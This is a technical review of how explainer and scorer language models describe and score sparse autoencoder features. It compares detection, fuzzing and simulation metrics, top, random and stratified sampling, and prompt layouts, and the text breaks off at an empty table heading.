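# How prompts, example sampling and model size affect automated explanations of sparse autoencoder features

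## How a sparse autoencoder feature is explained and scored

Automated explanation uses language models to describe what the internal parts of another language model respond to. One model, the explainer, receives texts on which a part is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where else the part is active. The description's score measures how well the scorer predicts this activity. Researchers use these scores to separate good descriptions from bad ones and to compare methods of dividing a model into parts. In both cases, they assume that the score depends mainly on the part being studied and only slightly on how they set up the test.

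Most of this work now concerns the features of sparse autoencoders. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and inside the model each token becomes a long list of numbers. It would be convenient if each neuron, the unit that produces one such number, stood for one thing. Usually it doesn't. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small model that responded to Korean text, academic citations, web requests and English dialogue alike. A common hypothesis is that models store more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the model's list of numbers as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from the few entries that remain. Rajamanoharan,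 Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the two steps as

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activity at one token, $f(x)$ is the long sparse list, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative or small values to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to keep $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda S(f(x))$ small. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises many or large nonzero entries in $f(x)$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

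A feature is one entry of $f(x)$, active on some tokens and zero on most. Some features are very simple. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found features that respond only to apostrophes, or only to the word "the". Bricken and colleagues started from 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features. When one team member rated interpretability by hand, he covered 162 features and neurons. Autoencoders for larger models have hundreds of thousands of features at each layer, so a complete set would need millions of descriptions, too many for people to write by hand.

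The automated method slightly predates its use on sparse autoencoders. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which they had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 and then predict their activity from the explanations. They released explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly, with a little over 1,000 reaching 0.8. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues each applied the procedure to sparse autoencoders and found that features scored better than neurons. Scores for the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders still ranged from 0.57 down to −0.11, with the lowest for the explanation "actions performed by a subject or object".

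### One feature from corpus to score

Many later studies adopted the version of the pipeline developed by the research group EleutherAI. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) extended the work to autoencoders trained on larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One of their features, which went through the pipeline in the typical way, is active in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "will return to about its".

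The researchers first ran the language model on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where and how strongly each feature was active. A feature's nonzero values make up its activation distribution. Features that are never active in the sample yield no examples, which limits what a study can cover. In the Gemma autoencoder with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in a layer were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the share that were never active fell to 5%. With a text collection closer to the training data, it fell to 1% even at 256 tokens.

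For each remaining feature, Paulo and colleagues picked 40 examples of 32 tokens, with the active tokens anywhere in the window. They put double angle brackets around the active tokens and listed the activation strengths after each example. The prompt also included worked demonstrations. In one, the brackets enclose "over the moon" in a text about a man's delight, the three words have strengths of 5, 6 and 9, and the sample answer describes common idioms with a positive tone. The explainer, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, had to write a short description without listing alternative interpretations, and could ignore uninformative examples. For the feature above, it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these often indicate a return or a reversal. Paulo and colleagues estimated that this stage costs $200 per million features.

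The experiments that compare settings then test each explanation on 200 texts. The feature is active on 100 of them, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and inactive on the other 100. The scorer receives the explanation with five shuffled texts at a time, so one feature takes 40 rounds. Based on the explanation, the scorer should accept "We needed to go back to" and reject "frozen pizzas, snacks".

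Paulo and colleagues preferred yes-or-no questions to predictions of strength because a feature is inactive almost everywhere, so most of its variation lies in whether it is active at all. A crude predictor that gave the feature's average strength when it predicted activity, and zero otherwise, would capture most of this variation.

### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

Three scores recur throughout this literature. They differ in what the scorer has to predict.

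In **detection**, the scorer decides for each text whether the feature is active anywhere in it. One demonstration in Paulo and colleagues' scoring prompt pairs an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", with five texts. In the answer key, the feature is active on a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and on one about tackles and guards. It is inactive on a text about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*, a notice about advertising and, less obviously, a sentence about a defensive end.

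The usual summary of such answers is balanced accuracy, the mean of the hit rate on active texts and the correct-rejection rate on inactive ones:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active texts accepted}}{\text{all active texts}}+\frac{\text{inactive texts rejected}}{\text{all inactive texts}}\right)$$

A scorer that accepted all three football sentences would have a hit rate of 2/2 and a correct-rejection rate of 2/3, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Chance is 0.5 for any mix of texts, because a scorer that accepts every text has a hit rate of 1 and a correct-rejection rate of 0. Plain accuracy depends on the mix. EleutherAI's first detection test had 50 active and 20 inactive texts per feature, so accepting every text would give a plain accuracy of 0.71. With 100 texts of each kind, the two measures are equal.

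The two halves of the formula measure different faults in an explanation. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it matches every active text but also some inactive ones. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the active texts where "stop" follows "won't". In practice, the broad explanation often still scores well, since randomly chosen inactive texts seldom contain "stop". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder negatives, which are texts where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active.

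**Fuzzing** tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are right. With the same football explanation, marks around "tight end" are correct, but marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches are wrong. The scorer can't rely on the topic to tell them apart, since both texts are about football. To make a wrongly marked example, EleutherAI marked as many inactive tokens as the average number of marks on the other examples. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that the details of this construction can give the answer away. Fuzzing also uses balanced accuracy, so chance is again 0.5.

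**Simulation** is the original score of Bills and colleagues and the most demanding of the three. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real values. Chen writes it, pooled over all tokens $t$ of all texts $s$, as

$$r=\frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

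where $a$ is the real activation, $\hat{a}$ the predicted one, and a bar denotes the mean. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as chance. Doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged, so only the pattern counts.

One feature in Paulo and colleagues' appendix has an explanation about logical operators and conjunctions. It is active only on "plus" in the phrase "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", and the scorer predicted this correctly. If we treat the eleven words as the tokens and assume the scorer gives the same value to each word it picks, picking only "plus" gives a correlation of 1. Picking both "plus" and "and", a natural mistake given the explanation, gives 0.67, and picking only "and" gives −0.1. The feature scored 0.73 over all its texts.

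In tests by Paulo and colleagues, random explanations scored close to these chance levels on average, with medians of 0.51 for detection and for fuzzing, and −0.02 for simulation. Explanations by Llama 3.1 70B had medians of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.29. But scores vary considerably between features. A quarter of the random explanations scored 0.57 or more on fuzzing, so a fuzzing score of 0.57 for one feature is very weak evidence that its explanation is good.

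The scores sometimes disagree widely. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, got 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection because it identified the right tokens but was too vague about the contexts in which they activate the feature. An explanation about web addresses got 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because recognising a marked link is easier than guessing which part of it is active. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. In a smaller comparison covering 81 explanations, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The three scores seem to measure related but different things, so a result on one does not guarantee the same result on another.

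Detection and fuzzing spread largely because they cost less than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as scorer and 100 texts per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 with a shortcut that requires access to the scorer's token probabilities, and $18,700 without the shortcut.

Scores with the same name can be calculated differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports detection and fuzzing scores as an area under the curve (AUC). For detection, this is the probability that a randomly chosen active text ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. Chance is 0.5 for both AUC and balanced accuracy, but an AUC of 0.75 is not equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

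### Top, random and stratified sampling

A common feature may be active on thousands of texts, but researchers give the explainer a few dozen at most. They choose these texts in three main ways.

Top sampling takes only the examples on which the feature is most active. Cunningham and colleagues measured each feature on 50,000 text fragments, kept the 20 with the highest activations, and gave GPT-4 five of those. Random sampling gives every active example the same chance of being chosen. Stratified sampling takes a fixed number of examples from each band of the activation distribution, for instance four from each tenth, for a total of 40.

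If each band holds a tenth of the available examples, random and stratified samples have the same make-up on average, and stratifying only removes chance variation. This variation is larger in smaller samples. A random sample of 40 misses the strongest tenth entirely about 1.5% of the time, and a random sample of ten does so about 35% of the time. Bands can also divide the range of activation values. Bricken and colleagues cut the range from zero to the maximum into intervals of equal width. Very strong activations are rare, so taking an equal number of examples from each interval gives them far more weight than using bands with equal numbers of examples would.

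Mixed sampling schemes are also common. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the distribution. Paulo and colleagues found that the sampling scheme affects both the wording of explanations and their scores.

Researchers choose the texts for scoring separately from the texts for explaining. They can explain from top examples and score over the whole distribution, or do the reverse. Cunningham and colleagues scored on five additional fragments that strongly activated the feature and five random ones. They would have preferred to use only random fragments, but ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, which will probably include no strong activations except those of the most common features. When they scored on random fragments alone, scores were significantly lower, but the features still scored higher than the alternatives.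 *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which applies the same kind of test to the neurons of a specially built model, uses ten texts that activate the neuron and ten that don't, and favors stronger activations when selecting the active texts. With 20 texts, one wrong answer changes a neuron's score by 0.05.

Most studies score an explanation on different texts from those used to write it, so that the score reflects prediction and not memory. Bricken and colleagues are explicit about this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead had Gemini Flash, a Google model, predict activations on the same sequences from which it had written the explanation. The model was not shown the true values when predicting, but an explanation that only listed the striking words in those sequences would still have scored well. Their comparison between types of autoencoder may still be valid, because they used the same procedure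 for each, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the explanations would work on new text.

### The settings behind a score

Before scoring an explanation, a researcher has to choose the explainer, its prompt, the number of examples, the sampling scheme, the scorer and the text corpus. Published studies have made very different choices.

| Study | Texts for the explainer | Texts for scoring | Explainer; scorer | Corpus |
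|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 5 from the top 20 | 5 strongly active, 5 random | GPT-4; GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText |
| Bricken and colleagues | 49: top, across intervals, random, and top tokens in other contexts | 60 others, from the same four groups | Claude 2 for both | The Pile |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 from across the distribution | 100 active, 100 inactive | Llama 3.1 70B for both | RedPajama-v2 |
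| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 10 top, plus 5 per quarter | Up to 50 active, 50 inactive | Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B, each testing the other's explanations | Separate sets of articles for explaining and scoring |

Some of these choices had little to do with interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the scorer because simulation needed token probabilities, which OpenAI's public API supplied for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. The models are also old. Even the 2026 study in the table relies on open models from 2024 and early 2025, so the score levels in this literature are best read as results for older models. The direction in which a score moves when only one setting changes may still carry over to current models.

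Van der Ben and colleagues propose that every paper report its corpus, sampling method, explainer and number of draws (random selections of examples), along with at least one measure of how stable the scores are. Their checklist omits the scorer and the prompt. They kept the scorer fixed in their own experiments and acknowledge that changing it can also change the scores.

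## Experiments on which activating examples the explainer sees

An explainer can only describe what its examples have in common, so different examples should lead to different explanations. Paulo and colleagues measured how much this choice affects the score by giving the explainer top, random or stratified samples. They tested every explanation in the same way, on active texts from each tenth of the activation distribution and an equal number of inactive texts. The experiment covered more than 500 features from the 131,000-feature Gemma 2 9B autoencoder, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the explanations. The table gives the median score for each sampling scheme.

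| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Stratified and random sampling scored almost the same, as expected given the similar make-up of their samples. Top sampling scored 0.04 lower than stratified sampling on fuzzing and 0.02 lower on detection. Paulo and colleagues call the difference significant, but it is small compared with the variation between features, where the middle half of scores spans about 0.2. It is also small compared with the advantage over random explanations, which on fuzzing was 0.26 for stratified sampling and 0.22 for top sampling.

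All three schemes show the explainer only texts on which the feature is active. When the paper contrasts "considering only the activating contexts" with sampling from the whole distribution, the rest of the passage makes clear that the quoted phrase refers to texts on which the feature is most strongly active, so the comparison is not between active and inactive texts.

Top sampling ranked first on the embedding score. A small model turns the explanation and each test text into vectors, and the score is the probability that an active text lies closer to the explanation than an inactive one does. The reversal is likely because top examples lead to explanations about topics. A text about food has a vector similar to that of the phrase "descriptions of food", but a sentence that contains "plus" does not resemble a remark about logical operators. The explanation of the "plus" feature scored 0.73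 on simulation but 0.43 on the embedding score, which is below chance. The embedding score also agreed poorly with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.32 against 0.69 for fuzzing, so top sampling's first place is weak evidence that its explanations are better.

An earlier experiment on GPT-2 points the same way as the fuzzing and detection results. In its July 2024 post, EleutherAI compared several ways of choosing examples:

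- the 10, 20 or 40 strongest examples
- 20 or 40 examples from among the 200 strongest
- 10, 20 or 40 random examples from the whole distribution
- a mixture of 20 from the strongest 200 and 20 from the whole distribution

Explanations written from the strongest activating examples scored lower on both detection and fuzzing than explanations written from examples across the whole distribution. Sampling from the strongest 200 examples instead of taking the very top ones still produced explanations that were too narrow. The detection results are probably better evidence than the fuzzing results, because the scorer, Llama 3 70B, mostly failed to detect wrongly marked tokens in the fuzzing test. The two scores did not correlate at all for explanations from random samples, although their rank correlation was 0.73 in Paulo and colleagues' later test on 800 explanations. The second experiment used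 a different language model and different autoencoders, but it is not a fully independent replication because the two teams overlapped and used similar tools.

EleutherAI said the result "makes sense" because scores should rise when the explainer sees examples like those used in the test. By the same reasoning, top sampling would have been the best match for a test that used only strongly active texts.

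### Strong and weak activations

Paulo and colleagues broke the results down by tenths of the activation distribution. With explanations from top examples, the scorer was better at rejecting inactive texts (higher specificity) but worse at accepting active ones (lower sensitivity), particularly in the weakest tenths. The hit rate fell from strong to weak activations under every sampling scheme, but it fell fastest under top sampling.

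Two features from the appendix illustrate this. The first is active on the word "buffer". From the top examples, the explainer described "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects, with physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing as typical contexts. From examples across the whole distribution, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The second explanation is less elegant, but it scored 0.93 on detection and 0.95 on fuzzing, while the first scored 0.74 and 0.80. At lower activation strengths, the feature apparently responds to the letters "buff" as much as to the concept of a buffer, which the top examples did not show.

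The second feature concerns food. When shown the top examples, the explainer wrote that the feature activates on descriptions of food or events involving food, often leftovers. This explanation scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. When shown examples from the whole distribution, the explainer wrote that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". That explanation scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, hardly better than chance.

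In the food case, the test texts came from every tenth of the distribution, and a balanced accuracy of 0.89 requires the scorer to accept at least 78% of the active texts. So most of the weakly active texts must have fitted the food explanation too, but Llama 3.1 70B missed the pattern when the examples were more varied. A more capable explainer might have found it, so this disadvantage of broad sampling might shrink with better models. The loss in the buffer case is different because no explainer could infer Buffy from texts about chemical buffers.

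Paulo and colleagues picked these two cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common either failure is, but they do show that the choice of examples can matter far more for a single feature than the medians suggest. Sampling from the whole distribution raised the detection score by 0.19 for one feature and lowered it by 0.35 for the other, while the median over all features moved by 0.02. Large gains and losses on individual features could easily cancel out and leave only a small average difference.

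### How the scoring texts can decide the winner

Whether a narrow or a broad explanation scores higher depends on the texts in the test. In a made-up example, a feature has one explanation of each kind. With the narrow explanation, the scorer accepts 95% of texts in the strongest tenth of the activation distribution, and this share falls evenly to 40% in the weakest tenth. The scorer also rejects 95% of inactive texts. With the broad explanation, it accepts 80% of active texts at every strength and rejects 85% of inactive ones.

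Over all ten tenths, the hit rate for the narrow explanation averages 67.5%, and its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{0.675+0.95}{2}=0.8125$$

For the broad explanation, the figure is $(0.80+0.85)/2=0.825$ whichever active texts the test uses.

| Active texts in the test | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest tenth only | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Strongest half | 0.889 | 0.825 |
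| All ten tenths | 0.8125 | 0.825 |
| Weakest tenth only | 0.675 | 0.825 |

The narrow explanation scores much higher on the most strongly activating texts but slightly lower over the whole distribution. If the test left out only the weakest tenth, the narrow explanation would still score higher, at 0.828 to 0.825. Paulo and colleagues make the same point about real studies, noting that researchers who explain a feature from its top examples and then score the explanation on a small, strongly active part of the distribution will not see the weakness of top sampling.

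Which explanation in the example is better depends on its use. Balanced accuracy gives active and inactive texts equal weight, but most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. In a search of 100,000 texts, of which 100 activate the feature, the scorer would find about 68 of the 100 with the narrow explanation, along with 5,000 false positives. With the broad one, it would find 80, along with 15,000 false positives. Many researchers would prefer the narrow explanation for this search, even though the broad one has the higher balanced accuracy.

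Some widely used tests favor strong activations. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing autoencoders, tests each explanation on 14 texts. Two are the feature's strongest, two are sampled in a way that favors strong activations, and ten are random. The explainer also sees top examples and examples from a weighted draw. In the made-up case, if all four active texts came from the strongest tenth and the ten random texts were all inactive, the scorer's plain accuracy would be 0.95 with the narrow explanation and 0.84 with the broad one. The narrow explanation would therefore win on the benchmark even though the broad one does better over the whole distribution.

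Researchers favor strong texts for a practical reason, since small random samples contain so few of them. Statisticians deal with this problem through importance sampling. They draw the informative cases more often than chance would and then give each of them less weight. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a text under ordinary random sampling, $q(x)$ its probability under the sampling actually used, and $h(x)$ what the text contributes to the score, then

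$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[h(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

Suppose half of the active test texts in the made-up case come from the strongest tenth. Without weights, the narrow explanation's hit rate rises to 80% and its balanced accuracy to 0.87, so it scores higher than the broad one. The correction gives each text from the strongest tenth a weight of $0.1/0.5=0.2$ and every other active text a weight of $0.9/0.5=1.8$. The narrow explanation's hit rate then returns to 67.5%, and the broad explanation scores higher again.

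*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to studies in which people rate explanations of neurons in image models. Such studies usually show raters only the images on which a neuron is most active. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), points out that these ratings don't show whether an explanation fits the weaker activations, or whether other images that fit the explanation activate the neuron. A better measure is the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept over all images. But having people label 50,000 images would cost about $600 per explanation.

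The ideal sample would favor the images that contribute most to this correlation. These are unknown until people have labelled the images, so Oikarinen and colleagues guessed them using SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They drew 80% of the sample according to these guesses and 20% at random, then applied the weights. This cut the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. With a better way of combining noisy ratings, the full study of 1,000 neuron–explanation pairs cost $2,160.

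In that study, the best of five explanation methods was Linear Explanations, the only one that tries to fit the entire range of activations, though its correlation was only about 0.2. Two methods that use language models to describe the most strongly activating images did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to overly specific explanations and partly to uneven quality. The methods differ in many other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. It also provides little direct evidence about sparse autoencoders. The earlier version suggests that language models might do better on sparse autoencoder features, because strongly activating inputs alone describe these features more fully than they describe neurons.

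### How much weak activations matter

The case for stratified sampling assumes that an explanation should cover weak activations. EleutherAI had some doubts about this, noting in its post that weak activations tend to be less related to the "true" feature, especially in smaller autoencoders. If they are mostly noise, the explainer should ignore them, and a test that includes them penalises good explanations.

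There is evidence that weakly activating texts are not all noise. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses an intruder task, in which people or models look at several texts that activate a feature and pick out one that doesn't belong. Accuracy was up to 20% higher with texts from the strongest tenth of the activation distribution than with texts from the weakest, but for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75% even in the lower tenths. When the intruder also activated the feature, but at a strength from a neighbouring tenth, accuracy was close to chance. It rose for more distant tenths but stayed below the level for intruders that didn't activate the feature. These results seem to fit a gradual change in what the texts have in common better than a sharp split between signal and noise.

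Work on ordinary neurons gives a stronger reason to care about weak activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng) found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that cause lower activations are often very different from those that cause the strongest, and hard to predict from them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate meanings that neurons mix together, so the problem should be milder for their features, but the buffer feature shows that it still occurs.

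The best choice of examples may depend on what the explanation is for. Top examples can show what a strong activation signals, but explaining what a feature does whenever it is active also requires examples from the rest of the distribution. Some recent studies, among them *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, sample the whole distribution. *DECODE* (2026) gathers 20 examples per feature, five from each quarter of the distribution, to capture the full range of activity. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain a feature directly from its decoder direction, the list of numbers that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Once trained, the model needs no example texts, so there is no need to choose between top and stratified samples at that stage.

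### Texts on which the feature is inactive

Even a perfect sample of activating texts doesn't show which similar texts fail to activate the feature. If every example is a harmful request, the explainer will reasonably write "harmful requests", but the feature may be inactive on many other harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

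Tian and colleagues tested features of a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, which has about a million features, on new texts meant to resemble each feature's activating examples. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation doesn't seem to be the reason, because human raters, who did not know which texts were which, judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The proportion of features that miss similar texts may well be higher in the autoencoder as a whole, because the study excluded rare features and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of the features and probably favored simple ones.

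In preliminary tests, Tian and colleagues added an automated description of the feature to the prompt, and the new texts became less likely to activate it. They thought that some of the descriptions were too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an extreme example from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from this description did not activate it at all. A more specific explanation, which named the programming language Dart and some of its objects, produced texts with high activations. Neuronpedia described another feature as "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The SAEExplainer researchers chose both cases to promote their own explainer, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

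Ordinary detection tests tend to miss errors of this kind because randomly chosen inactive texts seldom resemble the active ones. Harder negatives, which do resemble them, catch more of these errors and can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose that, in the made-up case, harder negatives lowered the correct-rejection rate from 95% to 85% for the narrow explanation and from 85% to 60% for the broad one. Over all ten tenths, the narrow explanation would then score 0.76 and the broad one 0.70. Switching to stratified active texts and switching to harder inactive texts can therefore shift the ranking in opposite directions, and a study that makes only one of these changes favors one kind of explanation.

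Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automated explanations are too broad and ignore the fact that one feature can have several meanings. To test explanations, they search for inactive sentences similar to the active ones, which are more likely to prove an explanation wrong. To generate explanations, they use a structured format with separate components and an explainer that revises its work over several rounds along a branching tree of candidates. They report that the format and the tree-based explainer improved explanations, and that the harder test exposed biases in existing methods. Because they made several changes together, the improvement can't be credited to counterexamples alone.

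### A hand check of 50 explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne, participants in the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, checked by hand how often automated explanations go wrong. They used Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard pipeline, to explain the first 50 of the 16,000 features in a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder. They judged each explanation by five criteria, including brevity, clear boundaries and coverage of most of the feature's activity. Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed at least one criterion.

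| Type of failure | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input when the feature is mainly about the model's next output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

If we treat this small sample as random, the true failure rate for this autoencoder could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. The criteria also require more than accuracy. One explanation failed because it listed markers of days and times in 89 words when a 14-word explanation would have been enough.

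Better examples could fix only some of these failures. Parkhamchuk and Payne blame the first group on pipelines that rely on the strongest activations and leave out weak ones and counterexamples. They cite Tian and colleagues for the claim that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but the figure is 82 of 1,347, or 6%. To recognise the seven output features, an explainer has to see which next words each feature makes more likely, and no selection of input texts shows this directly. One of the two factual errors came from a feature active on tokens that end in "u", which the explainer described as "short substrings". More examples might have helped, but language models often have trouble with the spelling of tokens.

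Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could gather the missing evidence. It could look at samples from different parts of the activation distribution, texts that did not activate the feature, and pairs of texts that differed only in the supposed trigger. It could also write its own counterexamples. For one feature that seemed to be about video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos, found that they did not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature was actually about recorded evidence. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which also wrote and scored the Delphi explanations.

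The richer evidence did not improve the scores. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, compared with 83.8% for Delphi, and each had the best explanation for 13 features. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 per million features. Part of the problem was that the agent forgot early findings and spent long stretches rewording explanations to gain a point or two, including 45 attempts in a row in one run.

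Human experts did much worse, with an average of 67.6% and a detection score of 58%. They had looked at weak activations, which Parkhamchuk and Payne found to be much noisier than the strongest ones, and had added qualifications to cover them. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was just "so far", and its detection score was 97.5%. The human explanation also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne see the low human scores as weak evidence that the features themselves limit what any explanation can achieve. In this case the scorer seems a more likely cause, because any text that contains "so far" fits both explanations, and a careful reader should have done about as well with the longer one.

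These results complicate the advice to show the explainer more of the distribution. Broader samples raised detection and fuzzing scores slightly in Paulo and colleagues' experiment, but in Parkhamchuk and Payne's, people who took weak activations into account wrote explanations that a small model could not apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne's best-scoring method was a simple script that tried several explanation strategies for each feature and kept the highest-scoring result. Its success fits the buffer and food cases, in which different features needed different samples. But the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so a fair test would score the chosen explanations again on new texts.

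## Experiments on the prompt and the number of examples

After choosing the examples, a researcher has to decide how to format them, how many to include, and what instructions to give the explainer. Several teams have varied these settings and measured mostly small effects, at least when the explainer was a fairly capable model.

### How examples are laid out

In the original method of Bills and colleagues, the prompt listed the tokens of each text one per line, each followed by its activation. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) objected that this layout takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself and is hard for a person to follow. They compared it with four simpler layouts on neurons of GPT-2 XL, using the same worked demonstrations in all five prompts, reformatted to fit each layout.

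| Layout | What the explainer sees | Tokens per prompt | Simulation: GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | Human rating: GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Every token with its activation | 2,338 | 0.096 / 0.121 | 3.49 / 4.37 |
| Summary | Plain text, then a list of the highly active tokens | 959 | 0.125 / 0.124 | 4.31 / 4.40 |
| Highlight | Text with the highly active tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.113 / 0.124 | 4.05 / 4.27 |
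| Highlight and summary | Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.124 / 0.119 | 4.20 / 4.35 |
| Highlight and summary with values | Brackets, and a list that includes activations | 1,360 | 0.109 / 0.122 | 3.84 / 4.31 |

The simulation scores are means over randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the explainer. Five members of the team rated explanations of more interpretable neurons from 1 to 5, without knowing which layout each explanation came from.

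With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, all four new layouts had significantly higher simulation scores than the original, although they used 42% to 62% fewer tokens. The layout with values scored 0.109, compared with 0.096 for the original. Since the two contain nearly the same information, the new layout probably scored higher because it is easier to read. Leaving out the values raised the score further, to 0.124. Lee and colleagues suggest that explainers struggle with too much complexity.

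With GPT-4, neither the simulation scores nor the ratings differed significantly between layouts. A better layout improved GPT-3.5's results about as much as switching to GPT-4, which cost 80 times as much to run. Lee and colleagues recommended the summary layout because it ranked first or second on every measure, but with GPT-4 the differences behind those ranks could easily be due to chance.

The original layout had the highest simulation score in one test with GPT-4, at 0.228 compared with 0.225 for the summary layout. That test used only neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's published results. Those results also came from GPT-4 with the original layout, so the selection favored that combination, and its lead disappeared on randomly chosen neurons.

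GPT-3.5 and GPT-2 XL are long out of date, and the study covered neurons, not sparse autoencoder features. The result most likely to carry over is that layout matters less as the explainer improves.

### Activation values and step-by-step reasoning

Later pipelines mostly kept the text whole and marked the active tokens. EleutherAI's pipeline could also mark only tokens whose activation exceeded a chosen fraction of the example's strongest activation, which helps when a feature is active on many tokens. Paulo and colleagues tested whether printing activation values after each example helped, and whether the explainer did better when it reasoned step by step. The table gives median scores, with Llama 3.1 70B again as both explainer and scorer.

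| Explainer's prompt | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
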